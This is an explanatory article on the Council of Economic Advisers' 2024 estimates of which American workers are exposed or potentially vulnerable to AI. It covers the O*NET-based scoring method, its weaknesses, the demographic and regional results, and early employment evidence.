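# The Council of Economic Advisers' 2024 Analysis of AI and Jobs

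## What was the Council asked to do, and what did it publish?

In 2024 the Council of Economic Advisers estimated that about 20 percent of American workers held jobs highly exposed to artificial intelligence (AI), and that about half of them, or 10 percent of all workers, were potentially vulnerable to displacement. It did not forecast that these workers would lose their jobs or predict total employment.

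The Council, which dates from 1946, is a group of economists in the Executive Office of the President that advises on economic policy. It writes the annual Economic Report of the President, a book-length review of economic conditions and policy questions. Jared Bernstein chaired the Council when it published its AI work.

### The instruction

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (2023), a wide-ranging directive on the safe development and use of AI. Section 6(a)(i) required the Council's chairman to send him a report on "the labor-market effects of AI" within 180 days. The law firm Mintz, in *Federal Agencies Take Sweeping Action* (2024), put the deadline at 27 April 2024. The one-sentence instruction specifies no method, data or group of workers, so the Council itself chose to estimate exposure occupation by occupation.

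Section 6(a)(ii) gave the Secretary of Labor the same 180 days to write a companion report on how well federal agencies could support workers displaced by AI and other technologies. That report had to assess unemployment insurance and the training programs under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, and to identify options for further help, including new legislation. The companion report helps explain why the Council tried to identify vulnerable occupations early. The Council later said one reason was that a program for displaced workers is easier to design if the government has some idea in advance of who they might be.

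### The March chapter and the July report

On 21 March 2024, 37 days before the deadline, the Council of Economic Advisers (2024) published its first results in the seventh chapter of that year's Economic Report of the President, titled *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the 48-page chapter explains how AI systems make predictions, why firms adopt them, and how the law on ownership, liability and competition might need to adapt. About thirteen pages in the middle deal with the labor market. In them, the Council identified the exposed occupations and broke the results down by earnings, demographic group and industry.

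The Council also suggested helping people who lose their jobs by building on Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program of retraining and support for workers displaced by foreign competition. The program had closed to new beneficiaries in 2022.

Egan's CNN article, *10% of US workers are in jobs most exposed to artificial intelligence*, described the chapter as the White House's most in-depth analysis to date of AI and the American workforce. The headline is slightly inaccurate because the Council counted 20 percent of workers as highly exposed. It singled out half of them because the exposed part of their work is also comparatively simple.

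The Council announced the companion paper, *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, on the White House blog on 10 July 2024. This technical report contains the formulas, the full list of activities treated as suited to AI, tests of other cut-off points and comparisons with other researchers' measures. It also has new results on workers' age, union membership and location, on job switching, and on how occupations had changed since 2007. The report introduced the label "potentially AI-vulnerable" for jobs that the Council had described in March only as having high exposure and low performance requirements. Performance requirements are the Council's measure of how difficult the exposed work is. The Council added little on policy in July and referred readers to the earlier chapter.

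In the July report, the Council wrote that it had developed its method "as directed by Executive Order 14110", referring to work already published in the March chapter of the Economic Report. It called the July paper a "companion report" containing results left out in March for reasons of format and length. This wording suggests that the March chapter was the response to Biden's instruction and that the July report extended the chapter. The dates fit this reading, since the July report appeared 74 days after the deadline and its tables are dated 8 May.

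No separate report to the President under section 6(a)(i) has been found. On 29 April 2024 the White House said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) that all the 180-day actions had been completed on schedule. Its text mentions neither a labor-market report from the Council nor the Labor Secretary's report on displaced workers. A second White House progress report, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), came out sixteen days after the July report and does not mention it either. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reports more than one hundred completed actions by the order's first anniversary.

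Either the Council treated the March chapter as its submission, or it sent Biden a separate document that the White House never released. The Council's wording in July favors the first explanation but does not prove it. An unpublished report would not have breached Executive Order 14110, because Biden's instruction to the Council did not require publication. He did ask for publication elsewhere in the order, telling his science advisers to make their report on AI in research publicly available and the Labor Secretary to "develop and publish" principles for employers.

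### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through Executive Order 14148 (2025). He confirmed the revocation to Congress in a letter of 17 March, printed as House Document 119-28 (2025). He also told the heads of two White House policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

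The Council's two publications were analysis and imposed no rules, so revoking the order did not retract their findings. The more practical loss was to follow-up work. At the end of the July report, the Council promised to keep analyzing new data and research, and conceded that its predictions "may well be proven wrong". But Biden had ordered only a single report, so further work depended on the Council's own promise, and after January 2025 both the order and the Biden administration were gone. The July report is now on an archived website that is no longer updated. The Council did publish its method in enough detail for outsiders to check the predictions themselves, which was one of its stated aims.

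### Five federal data sources

The Council combined data from five federal sources, linking them by occupation, because it could not directly look up which workers AI had helped or replaced.

| Source | Who runs it | What it measures | What the Council used it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| O*NET | Employment and Training Administration, Labor Department | What each occupation involves | Scoring occupations for AI exposure and for the difficulty of the exposed work |
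| American Community Survey | Census Bureau | Who holds which jobs, with their earnings, education, age and place of residence | Counting and describing the workers in each scored occupation |
| Current Population Survey | Census Bureau, for the Bureau of Labor Statistics | Work status and occupation of people in a sample of households | Following workers from one year to the next to see who changes jobs |
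| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Which occupations employers in each industry use, and what they pay | Estimating how much of each industry's workforce is exposed |
| Current Employment Statistics | Bureau of Labor Statistics | How many jobs employers in each industry have on their payrolls | Comparing job growth in 2023 with the earlier trend |

For billing clerks, for example, O*NET rates how important each of 41 general work activities is to the job and the level at which the clerk must perform it. The activities are broad, such as processing information or handling objects, and the ratings come from worker surveys and analysts' assessments. The Council calculated the occupation's scores from these ratings. It then used the 2022 American Community Survey to find how many people worked as billing clerks, what they earned and where they lived,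 down to districts of at least 100,000 people. It included only people who worked full-time all year and weighted them by their hours, so its headline percentages leave out part-time and seasonal workers.

The Council used the remaining sources to study change over time. Interviewers for the Current Population Survey speak to some of the same people a year apart, so the Council could see whether a billing clerk in 2022 was still one in 2023, and whether such changes of occupation had become more or less common since 2015–2019. It also combined the two employer surveys, one showing which industries employ billing clerks and the other showing whether those industries added jobs faster or slower in 2023 than between 2007 and 2019.

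The exposure score is based on O*NET, and hours from the American Community Survey serve only as weights. O*NET is a Labor Department product, but a different agency runs it from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Council uses the Bureau's figures on jobs and payrolls mainly to look for effects. Because a fall in payrolls cannot make an occupation look more exposed, the Council could compare its scores with the employment figures without circular reasoning.

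All of this depends on knowing people's occupations, which the federal government records rather poorly. The Council acknowledged in the March chapter that survey answers about occupation contain substantial error, that unemployment insurance programs struggle to collect the information in a standard form, and that the best administrative records on American workers omit it. A billing clerk who loses her job and retrains over three years would be hard to track in any of these sources. O*NET's ratings can also lag behind changes in the work, because its staff do not update every occupation every year.

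### Typists, paralegals and the task-based view

The Council scored jobs by their activities because it followed what economists call the task-based view of technology. In an older model, skill-biased technological change, workers are grouped by education, and new technology raises the demand for educated ones. In the March chapter, the Council used typists and paralegals to show where that model falls short. The two groups had similar average schooling, but after the personal computer arrived, the number of typists dwindled while paralegals' employment and earnings rose. Roofers' work stayed much as it had been for decades.

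In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed sorting workers by what they do instead. Their framework separates routine tasks from nonroutine ones, and manual tasks from analytic ones. Computers took over many routine tasks and made people who did nonroutine analytic work more productive, but they changed nonroutine manual work much less. Economists call it substitution when technology does the work in the worker's place, as happened to typists, and complementarity when it makes the worker's contribution more valuable, as seems to have happened to paralegals. Routine work was common in middle-wage jobs, which is why many economists connect computers with the decline of those jobs.

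Both outcomes can occur within one job, because most jobs are bundles of tasks. The Council gave the example of a school bus driver. If AI could drive the bus, the job might change a great deal rather than disappear, because someone might still have to watch the children, keep order and see them safely on and off.

Conventional software needed explicit rules, so automation was largely limited to work that someone could write down as a procedure. AI systems that learn from data can take on tasks that people perform without being able to explain how. The Council therefore kept the principle that a worker's exposure depends on tasks, but it did not assume that automation would remain largely limited to routine work.

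The Council declined to predict total employment mainly because a list of today's tasks cannot show which new ones will appear. According to research the Council cited, about 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940.

Jobs in which AI is likely to replace people and jobs in which it is likely to assist them can both score high on exposure. To tell them apart, the Council measured difficulty as well as exposure. It assumed that AI can replace people most cheaply where the exposed work is simple, and is more likely to assist them where it is hard.

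## How did the Council turn job ratings into a measure of risk?

The Council of Economic Advisers gave every occupation two scores, one for its exposure to AI and one for the difficulty of the exposed work, and set a cut-off for each. The scores are simple to calculate, but they depend on a judgment about which work activities are suitable for AI, and the Council took its list of those activities from others.

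### Sixteen activities

The list comes from *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* (Kochhar 2023), a study for the nonpartisan Pew Research Center. Pew's analysts used their "collective judgment" to sort O*NET's 41 work activities into three groups, based on how likely it was that AI at the time could replace or assist a person doing each activity.

| Pew's rating | Activities | The Council's treatment |
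|---|---|---|
| High (16) | Getting information; monitoring processes, materials or surroundings; processing information; checking compliance with standards; analyzing data; making decisions and solving problems; thinking creatively; scheduling; controlling machines and processes; operating vehicles or equipment; working with computers; drafting and specifying technical devices; documenting information; performing for or working directly with the public; administrative activities; monitoring and controlling resources | Exposed |
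| Medium (16) | Identifying objects, actions and events; inspecting equipment; estimating quantities; judging qualities; updating and using knowledge; developing objectives and strategies; organizing and prioritizing work; interpreting information for others; communicating with colleagues; communicating with outsiders; selling or influencing; coordinating others' work; training and teaching; guiding subordinates; giving advice; staffing | Other |
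| Low (9) | General physical activities; handling and moving objects; repairing mechanical equipment; repairing electronic equipment; maintaining relationships; assisting and caring for others; resolving conflicts and negotiating; building teams; coaching and developing others | Other |

Kochhar and his colleagues quickly agreed to rate some activities, such as processing information as high and general physical activities as low. When they were unsure, they looked at the detailed tasks that O*NET lists under the activity and asked whether AI could affect most of them. "Performing for or working directly with the public" covers 14 such tasks. They thought AI could do little of the auditioning, comedy or dancing on that list but much of the customer service and music-making, so they rated the whole activity as high. They rated coaching as low because most of its tasks involve personal interaction.

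The 16 high-exposure activities were chosen by informed judgment, without testing what AI systems could do. The Council kept all 16 and justified them as the ones where AI seemed most feasible, given its current and expected capabilities. In the March chapter, the Council had described its measure as an extension of Pew's.

### The exposure score

O*NET publishes an average importance rating for each activity in each occupation, from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important). Some activities get higher ratings than others across the whole economy. To give each activity equal weight, the Council converted every rating into a standardized score, or z-score:

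> z = (the occupation's rating − the average rating across the workforce) ÷ the standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely ratings for that activity vary between occupations. The Council weighted occupations by hours worked when it calculated the average and standard deviation, so common jobs counted for more than rare ones. To use invented numbers, if processing information has an average importance of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an occupation that rates it 3.9 gets a z-score of 1.

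The exposure score compares the two groups of activities:

> Exposure = (sum of the importance z-scores for the 16 exposed activities ÷ 16) − (sum of the importance z-scores for the other 25 activities ÷ 25)

If a hypothetical job's exposed activities average 0.45 in importance and its other activities average −0.26, its exposure score is 0.45 − (−0.26) = 0.71. The exposed activities are about 0.7 standard deviations more important to that job than the rest of its work. A score of zero means that the two groups are equally important relative to the average job.

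The score is the difference between two averages, so it does not measure how much AI-suited work a job contains. An occupation that averages −0.49 on exposed activities and −1.20 on the others also scores 0.71, although its exposed activities matter less than they do in the average job. A job can also score low when many kinds of activity matter a great deal to it. Human resources managers have the lowest exposure score of any occupation, −0.67, although their AI-suited work is more difficult than most people's. Their score is low because the other 25 activities, which include staffing, coaching and negotiating, matter even more to the job.

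The Pew Research Center's arithmetic was slightly different. Its *Methodology for O*NET analysis* uses the example of mechanical drafters, who prepare working diagrams of machinery. Their unstandardized importance ratings average 3.28 for high-exposure activities, 2.88 for medium and 2.16 for low. These averages add up to 8.32, so the high-exposure share is 3.28 ÷ 8.32, or 0.39. This calculation gives the medium and low groups equal weight. The Council pooled them, so activities Pew considered moderately exposed make up 16 of the 25 in the Council's comparison group, or 64 percent.

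The Council ranked occupations by exposure and found that the scores rose smoothly, with no natural cut-off. It followed Pew in calling the top quarter of occupations highly exposed, counting each occupation once regardless of how many people work in it. The cut-off is a score of about 0.25, and the occupations above it account for 20 percent of employment.

The headline figure therefore depends heavily on the decision to count the top quarter of jobs as the most exposed. The Council acknowledged that moving this cut-off automatically changes the share of affected workers. Kochhar had found a similar share, 19 percent of workers, in the most exposed jobs, which is unsurprising because both analyses used the same list of activities and the same cut-off.

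### The difficulty score

Kochhar measured only exposure and left open whether the exposed workers would lose their jobs to AI. The Council tried to go further by using O*NET's level ratings.

The level scale has seven points, with examples to guide the people filling it in. For checking compliance with standards, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Work Activities Questionnaire* (2021) lists reviewing forms for completeness near the bottom of the scale, evaluating a complicated insurance claim near the middle, and ruling on a complicated motion in court near the top. Compliance can therefore be rated equally important in two occupations but at very different levels.

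The Council standardized the level ratings in the same way as the importance ratings and averaged them over the exposed activities only:

> Performance requirements = sum of the level z-scores for the 16 exposed activities ÷ 16

The Council split occupations at the median difficulty score for the whole workforce, weighted by hours. It classed highly exposed occupations below the median as potentially AI-vulnerable. The exposure and difficulty scores have a correlation of only 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so this split was likely to leave about half of the exposed workers on each side. The estimate that 10 percent of workers are vulnerable therefore depends a good deal on the two cut-offs, as the 20 percent figure for highly exposed workers does on the exposure cut-off.

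The Council made this split because it assumed that harder work costs more to automate. A firm might cheaply replace someone who checks forms for missing entries. Replacing someone who decides complicated legal questions would be much harder, so the firm is more likely to buy AI that helps that person work faster.

The Council gave reasons to doubt its assumption. Difficult work tends to pay better, so automating it saves an employer more, which could justify the higher cost. Workers in simple jobs might also use AI to take on harder tasks. The Council cited research on call centers in which the least experienced and least skilled workers gained the most productivity from an AI assistant. It concluded that current job requirements may not predict who will be helped or harmed.

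### How the scores sort occupations

The July report lists both scores for the 25 most exposed and 25 least exposed occupations. Eight of these occupations show how the method works and where its results look odd.

| Occupation | Exposure | Performance requirements | Percentile of requirements | Council's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility interviewers, government programs | 0.92 | 0.06 | 53rd | Exposed, high requirements |
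| Judicial law clerks | 0.80 | −0.58 | 20th | Potentially AI-vulnerable |
| Electrical engineers | 0.75 | 1.35 | 100th | Exposed, high requirements |
| Billing and posting clerks | 0.71 | −0.98 | 9th | Potentially AI-vulnerable |
| Commercial and industrial designers | 0.71 | 0.02 | 49th | Potentially AI-vulnerable |
| Dishwashers | −0.45 | −0.16 | 40th | Not highly exposed |
| Writers and authors | −0.50 | −1.11 | 7th | Not highly exposed |
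| Human resources managers | −0.67 | 0.60 | 85th | Not highly exposed |

Billing clerks and electrical engineers are almost equally exposed to AI, but their difficulty scores are 2.33 standard deviations apart. The Council's reasoning therefore suggests that AI is more likely to replace the clerks and assist the engineers. The difficulty score was meant to identify this kind of contrast.

The results are less convincing for occupations near the median difficulty score. Eligibility interviewers, who determine whether people qualify for government benefits, have the highest exposure score, but they are not classed as vulnerable because their difficulty score is just above the median. Industrial designers are classed as vulnerable because theirs is just below it, even though their exposed work is very slightly harder than the workforce average. The two occupations' difficulty scores differ by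 0.04. Since each score averages 16 ratings, changing one of the designers' ratings by about 0.64 of a standard deviation would close the gap. The Council advised caution with the rankings because minor choices about definitions could easily change them.

### How much do the checks confirm?

The Council tested its exposure cut-off by trying a looser one, at the 50th percentile of occupations, and a stricter one, at the 90th. The share of exposed workers changed, but the pattern across the earnings distribution did not change much. Exposure was still highest in the lower-middle part, and so was the combination of high exposure and low requirements. This supports the Council's general account of where exposure lies, but it does not justify choosing 20 percent over some other total or trusting the category of an occupation near a cut-off.

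The Council also compared its exposure scores with other researchers' measures. The correlation with Kochhar's underlying scores was 0.95, which mostly shows that standardizing the ratings and pooling the medium and low groups made little difference. It cannot show that the 16 activities were the right ones, because both measures use the same list. The other measures also correlated positively with the Council's, but this is weak confirmation because many of them draw on O*NET too, and an error in the database could affect several at once.

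None of the comparison measures includes an equivalent of the difficulty score. The Council conceded that these measures offered only limited support for its predictions about complementarity and substitution.

For a more relevant check, the Council used measures of routine, abstract and manual work that David Autor and David Dorn had published in 2013 to study the effects of computers. They describe abstract work as largely creative, problem-solving and coordination tasks. The Council found that abstract work had a correlation of 0.61 with performance requirements and 0.06 with exposure. Vulnerable occupations also involved substantially less abstract work than other jobs.

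The difficulty score measures something that exposure doesn't, and it is related to abstract work, the kind that earlier technology complemented. This is the best evidence the Council offered for what the score means. It supports the vulnerability split only if AI also complements abstract work, which the Council presented as a possibility rather than a finding.

### Writers, drivers and the choice of activities

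Writers and authors are among the 25 least exposed occupations, which is surprising given that AI is known for producing text. The Council did not publish the ratings behind the writers' score, but the formula suggests a possible explanation. There is no work activity called writing. Thinking creatively and documenting information raise the exposure score, while interpreting information for others, giving advice and communicating with outsiders lower it.

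In the U.S. Department of Labor's questionnaire, interpreting information means translating it or explaining what it means and how someone can use it. Pew's analysts gave this activity a medium rating, but in the Council's formula it counts fully against exposure, just as lifting boxes does. One such decision can have a large effect. If interpreting information were two standard deviations more important in the invented occupation with a score of 0.71 than in the average job, moving that single activity into the exposed group would raise the score to about 0.90. That increase is most of the distance between zero and the cut-off.

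Operating vehicles and controlling machines, by contrast, count as exposed. Kochhar included driving cars in his definition of AI but said that his analysis left out robots and AI-enabled machines that perform physical tasks. That distinction is hard to apply to activities that consist of running physical equipment. Counting the two activities as exposed probably helps explain why operators of drilling and boring machines rank 16th for exposure and airline pilots 17th, ahead of paralegals and bookkeeping clerks.

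### Can the level ratings bear the weight?

The difficulty score depends on O*NET's level scale, which two reviewers had wanted to abolish. In *Dissent*, Sanchez and Autor (2010) objected to parts of a National Academies review of O*NET in which they had taken part. Autor is one of the economists whose task-based framework the Council adopted. Using the ratings for 832 occupations, Sanchez and Autor found a correlation of 0.92 between importance and level for work activities. Which scale respondents used explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in the ratings. They argued that the level scale added cost and almost no information, and they called its examples "questionable and often disconcerting".

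The correlation between the Council's two scores is only 0.28, but that doesn't refute the objection, because the exposure score subtracts the importance of the other 25 activities and the performance requirements score does not. This subtraction could leave the two scores only loosely related even if every level rating duplicated the importance rating.

Duplication would, however, change the meaning of the vulnerable category. A low score for performance requirements would mean that the 16 exposed activities are relatively unimportant in a job, and a high exposure score would mean that the other 25 are even less important. The method would therefore select jobs with a narrow range of activities, whether or not the work was easy. Sanchez and Autor's figure may overstate the problem in the Council's data, because they compared ratings across activities as well as occupations, while the Council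 first removed average differences between activities.

Some of the published scores seem to measure breadth more than difficulty. Judicial law clerks, who assist judges, are at the 20th percentile of performance requirements and writers are at the 7th, while dishwashers are at the 40th. Dishwashers are unlikely to do harder analytical work than law clerks, so the ranking probably arises because the Council averaged all 16 levels equally, whether or not an activity matters in the job. A law clerk may analyze information at a very high level, but this counts no more toward the score than operating vehicles or controlling machines.

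The U.S. Department of Labor instructs questionnaire respondents to skip the question about an activity's level if they mark the activity as not important. The Council's formula needs a level for all 16 activities in every occupation, but the Council did not explain in its appendix how it handled any missing levels.

The examples on the scale had also become outdated. Crawford, Reeder and colleagues (2021) reported in _O*NET Level Scale Anchor Updates_ that nobody had modernized them since the mid-1990s. Their team reviewed the 123 examples for work activities and replaced or revised 32. For instance, they replaced tending a highway toll booth with checking tickets at a concert. They tried to keep each new example at the same point on the scale, so the changes should not have shifted the ratings much. But O*NET updates occupations at different times, so the August 2023 release that the Council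 used probably mixed answers given under the old and new wording.

A better-maintained scale would still rank work by how hard it is for people, but the Council needed to know how costly it is to automate, and the two can differ. In the U.S. Department of Labor's questionnaire, driving a car is the example near the bottom of the scale for operating vehicles, while creating new computer software is near the top of the scale for thinking creatively. Yet the Council had used self-driving cars in the March chapter to show that good predictions are not enough for automation, since older cars lack the necessary sensors. Creating software requires no such equipment, so driving could easily cost an employer more to automate, even though it is easier for people.

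## Which workers did the Council think were at risk?

The Council of Economic Advisers assigned its two scores to the full-time, year-round workers in the 2022 American Community Survey. It classified 20 percent of them as highly exposed and 10 percent as potentially AI-vulnerable. These totals depend largely on where it set the cut-offs, so the differences between groups of workers are more informative.

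### Occupations and industries

The Council gives everyone in an occupation the same scores, so its results for women, older people and rural districts reflect only the mix of jobs those people hold. Architecture and engineering is the most exposed major occupational group. Ninety percent of its workers have highly exposed jobs, but only 4 percent are potentially vulnerable, because their exposed work is on average 0.81 standard deviations harder than the workforce's. Potentially vulnerable workers are most common in office and administrative support and in transportation. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2024), summarizing the Council's results, said that nearly half of office and administrative workers were at risk.

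Legal services is the most exposed industry, with 41 percent of its employment exposed and 23 percent vulnerable. Dentists' offices have a larger vulnerable share, 26 percent, though a smaller share of their employment is exposed, 37 percent. Oil and gas extraction also has 37 percent of its employment exposed, but only 13 percent of its workers are vulnerable.

Taxi and limousine services also have a vulnerable share of 26 percent, and logging has exposed and vulnerable shares of 20 percent each. These industries probably rank high because the Council counted operating vehicles and controlling machines as activities suited to AI.

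### Earnings, education and sex

The Council ranked occupations by average pay and divided them into ten groups, or deciles. Exposure is highest in the third and fourth deciles from the bottom, where more than a third of workers have highly exposed jobs. The share is lower in the middle of the range and rises again to more than a quarter in the top two deciles.

Billing clerks, proofreaders and municipal clerks are in the lower-middle part of the range, and their exposed work is fairly simple. Electrical engineers and airline pilots are in the top decile and do much harder exposed work. Vulnerability is therefore concentrated in the lower middle. Egan reported that nearly 40 percent of workers in the third decile were both highly exposed and in jobs with low requirements. In its text, the Council said only that more than a third of the decile's workers were exposed.

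In the March chapter, the Council broke the results down by demographic group:

| Group | Highly exposed | Potentially vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 20% | 10% |
| Men | 19% | 9% |
| Women | 20% | 12% |
| White | 20% | 10% |
| Black | 19% | 12% |
| Hispanic | 17% | 11% |
| Asian | 23% | 7% |
| Native American | 19% | 12% |
| Other | 22% | 11% |
| Did not finish high school | 11% | 9% |
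| High school graduate | 17% | 14% |
| Some college | 22% | 14% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 21% | 6% |

Education makes the biggest difference. High school graduates are less likely than degree holders to have an exposed job but more than twice as likely to have a vulnerable one. About four in five exposed high school graduates are vulnerable, compared with fewer than one in three exposed degree holders. Workers who did not finish high school are not the most at risk, since only 11 percent are exposed and their vulnerable share is slightly below average.

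Men and women are almost equally exposed, but women are about a third more likely to be vulnerable. If equal numbers of men and women worked full-time, women would make up about 57 percent of the vulnerable group.

A later study found a much greater gender imbalance among at-risk workers. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, identified 6.1 million workers, 4.2 percent of their sample, who were highly exposed to AI and had little capacity to adapt if they lost their jobs. Women make up about 86 percent of that group, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Manning and Aguirre's group consists largely of clerical and administrative workers, while the Council's also includes drivers and loggers, who are mostly men. If AI replaces clerks well before it replaces drivers, the Council's figures understate women's share of the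 early job losses.

### Age and union membership

Exposure is lowest among workers under 25 and roughly level after that, but vulnerability keeps rising with age. The Council thought this was partly because younger workers are more likely to have finished college. It worried about older workers because they have fewer years to earn back the cost of retraining. The studies it cited differ on how much harder job loss is for them. An American study from 1993 found only modest differences by age, while more recent European work found that older workers suffered particularly badly.

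Few exposed workers have a union to bargain over how their employer uses AI. Union members make up 9 percent of exposed workers, compared with 10 percent of all wage and salary workers, and vulnerable workers are not especially likely to be members.

### City and country

In March the Council concluded that AI's effects would probably be strongest in cities. It found that the average worker's neighborhood was more than three times as densely populated in the most exposed areas as in the least exposed. The pattern for vulnerable jobs was less clear, because the areas with the most of them and the areas with the fewest were both fairly dense, and sparser areas were often in between.

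For the July report, the Council instead grouped areas by population density and found that vulnerable jobs were somewhat more common in less densely populated ones. Many rural areas ranked high for vulnerability but not especially high for exposure.

The March and July findings are compatible, because cities can contain districts with very many vulnerable workers and others with very few, while rural areas are slightly worse off on average. But the Council changed its emphasis. In March it warned that some urban areas might suffer widespread displacement, and in July that rural areas could be more susceptible to damage spreading through the local economy.

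The Council also listed the 25 local areas with the highest exposure and the 25 with the highest vulnerability. Only the southern part of Manatee County, Florida, is on both lists. Several of the most exposed areas are in Silicon Valley or around Washington, D.C. The most vulnerable include southwest Arkansas and southwest Nebraska, but also parts of Dallas and Miami Gardens.

One sentence in the July report confuses the contrast. The Council wrote that parts of Silicon Valley had "among the lowest rates of AI-related performance requirements" in the country. Gilbert + Tobin thought this referred to the helpers who support the technology workers. But the Council probably meant that few workers there had exposed jobs with low performance requirements, because it was explaining that heavily exposed places are often not the most vulnerable.

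Exposure and vulnerability differ little between large regions. Across the Census Bureau's nine divisions, exposure runs from 18.5 percent in the East South Central states, which include Alabama and Kentucky, to 20.5 percent in the Pacific states. Vulnerability runs from 9.4 percent in New England to 11.3 percent in the West North Central states, which include Iowa and Nebraska. That gap of 1.9 percentage points is much smaller than the 8-point gap between high school graduates and degree holders. The Council called the link with population density weak even at the local level.

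Manning and Aguirre's vulnerable clerical workers also tend to live in less dense towns and cities, according to eWeek's *Brookings Warns Clerical Work Faces AI Displacement Risk*. This is only partly independent support for the July finding, because the pair's measure of adaptability includes the density of the local labor market, along with savings, age and how easily skills transfer, according to the think tank Brookings. Workers in sparse areas are therefore more likely to be classed as vulnerable.

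### What did the Council conclude about displacement?

The Council wrote in the March chapter that its figures did not mean the vulnerable 10 percent would "inevitably lose their jobs". It expected many jobs to change without disappearing, as in its school bus example. It pointed out that airlines still employ pilots more than a century after the first autopilots. An AI system that works unaided in one setting might also need extensive human help in another, or cost too much to be worth adopting.

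The Council's scores could not predict total employment, so it looked to history. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would work no more than 15 hours a week within a century, yet prime-age Americans still worked close to 40, and the share of them in work was near its long-term high. The Council therefore thought the case for permanent displacement across the labor market was limited. It still warned that many people could lose their existing jobs in the transition to AI, and that such losses can do lasting harm even when most of them find new work.

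When the Council of Economic Advisers (2024) announced the July report, it said it continued to find "little evidence that AI will negatively impact overall employment". This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the exposure scores could not have provided such evidence. The historical record is relevant, but it covers only earlier technologies.

The Council also did not predict when any displacement would occur. It noted that several researchers expected sizeable productivity gains within the decade and that effects on jobs could follow a similar timetable, but it could not test this with its own method.

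The vulnerable category also leaves out some kinds of harm. For example, an employer could use AI to monitor staff more closely or give them less autonomy, even where AI makes them more productive.

Journalists generally reported the Council's caution about job losses, but they were less careful about what the 10 percent measured. The Fox Business headline, *10% of US workers in roles with high exposure to AI*, should have said 20 percent, although the article had both figures right. Below the headline, Fox Business also changed "performance requirements" to "performance standards", which could suggest that employers tolerate poor work, when the Council meant that the work is relatively simple.

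Axios's *10% of workers are vulnerable to AI, advisers tell Biden* left out "potentially," which the Council would attach to "vulnerable" in July. The article said that 20 percent of workers were highly exposed and that "10% of them" had low requirements. Taken literally, that would make the vulnerable group only 2 percent of workers.

In the Council's figures, workers without degrees are more likely to be vulnerable, but those who did not finish high school are the least exposed educational group. Egan wrote more broadly that workers with less education and lower incomes were especially exposed. All three outlets reported that the 10 percent would not necessarily lose their jobs, and used the school bus example. Bernstein, the Council's chair, told Egan that it was wrong to start by assuming that AI would "massively displace workers".

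### Could AI widen inequality?

If AI replaces people in lower-middle-wage jobs and makes well-paid workers more productive, incomes will probably become more unequal. The Council considered this possible and cited a 2024 survey of Texas executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Most firms adopting AI expected no change in their need for workers. Among those that expected a change, the most common plans were to employ fewer low- and middle-skilled people and more high-skilled ones. This fits the Council's account, but it reflects only the plans of a minority of adopters in one state.

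The Council also presented an argument for the opposite outcome. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) suggested that AI could combine information and rules with a worker's experience to support difficult decisions. More people could then do some of the work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and software engineers. If so, workers in jobs with low performance requirements today might have the most to gain. Autor called this "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible".

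The call-center study, in which the least skilled workers gained the most, offers some support. The Council suggested that an AI assistant might be especially useful for training novices, and that one trained on data from existing workers might not be able to outperform the best of them. But the study showed only that workers became more productive at the job they already had, not that they could move into expert work or that their employer would still need as many of them.

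Pay also depends on how many people are qualified for the jobs in demand. The share of Americans aged 25 and over with at least four years of college rose from 26 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2022, and the Council thought this growing supply of educated workers had helped keep recent wage growth fairly even. If AI raises demand for highly paid workers, the supply of qualified people will have to keep growing quickly for the gains to be broadly shared.

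The Council proposed targeting help by occupation and place. Basing eligibility on occupation could spare workers the difficulty of proving that they lost their jobs because of AI, but the government would need better records of who works in which occupation. Local aid would have to go where vulnerable workers live, which is often not where exposure is highest. The Council thought population density would help only modestly in finding these workers.

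## Have the employment data shown the displacement it warned of?

The kinds of clerical jobs that the Council of Economic Advisers considered vulnerable are disappearing, and white-collar hiring has slowed. It is unclear how much AI has contributed to either trend. The Council's vulnerable occupations were already growing slowly years before anyone used generative AI at work. Some of the newer evidence concerns young people struggling to find a first job, whom the Council's figures did not count.

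### The Council's four tests

In the July report, the Council of Economic Advisers checked whether its vulnerable occupations were already doing worse than other jobs.

The most recent check used payroll figures for 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. For each industry, the Council compared job growth in 2023 with the trend from 2007 to 2019, then plotted the difference against the share of the industry's workers in exposed jobs. If AI were rapidly replacing people, job growth should have fallen well below trend in industries with many such workers. The Council found only a slight tendency for this to happen, and thought that substantial replacement would have produced a stronger one.

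Industry totals can hide displacement, however. If a law firm dismissed two billing clerks and hired two lawyers, its payroll count would not change. Most industries employ a mix of exposed and less exposed workers, and many of the industries with the most exposed workforces are small. The Council also thought 2023 was probably too early to see much effect, because many firms had not yet reorganized their work around AI.

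The data on occupations showed a clearer pattern over a longer period. For nearly two decades, employment grew more slowly in vulnerable occupations than in exposed occupations with high requirements or in those with little exposure. The gap between the two exposed groups widened in the late 2010s, and all three groups grew at similar rates between 2021 and 2022. This is good evidence of weak demand for vulnerable work, but the timing does not fit generative AI as the cause. The Council also left out occupations absent from the 2022 American Community Survey, so it may have missed jobs that technology had already eliminated.

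The Council used the Current Population Survey to compare job changes in 2022–23 with those in 2015–2019. People had become slightly more likely to move into exposed work with high requirements and slightly less likely to move into vulnerable work, whatever job they started in. Workers in vulnerable jobs had also become more likely to change occupation, mostly to jobs with little exposure to AI.

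These shifts are small and have more than one explanation. The survey comparison does not distinguish clerks who lost their jobs from those who left for better jobs. Fewer people were leaving employment altogether in 2023, so some of the moves may reflect a strong job market.

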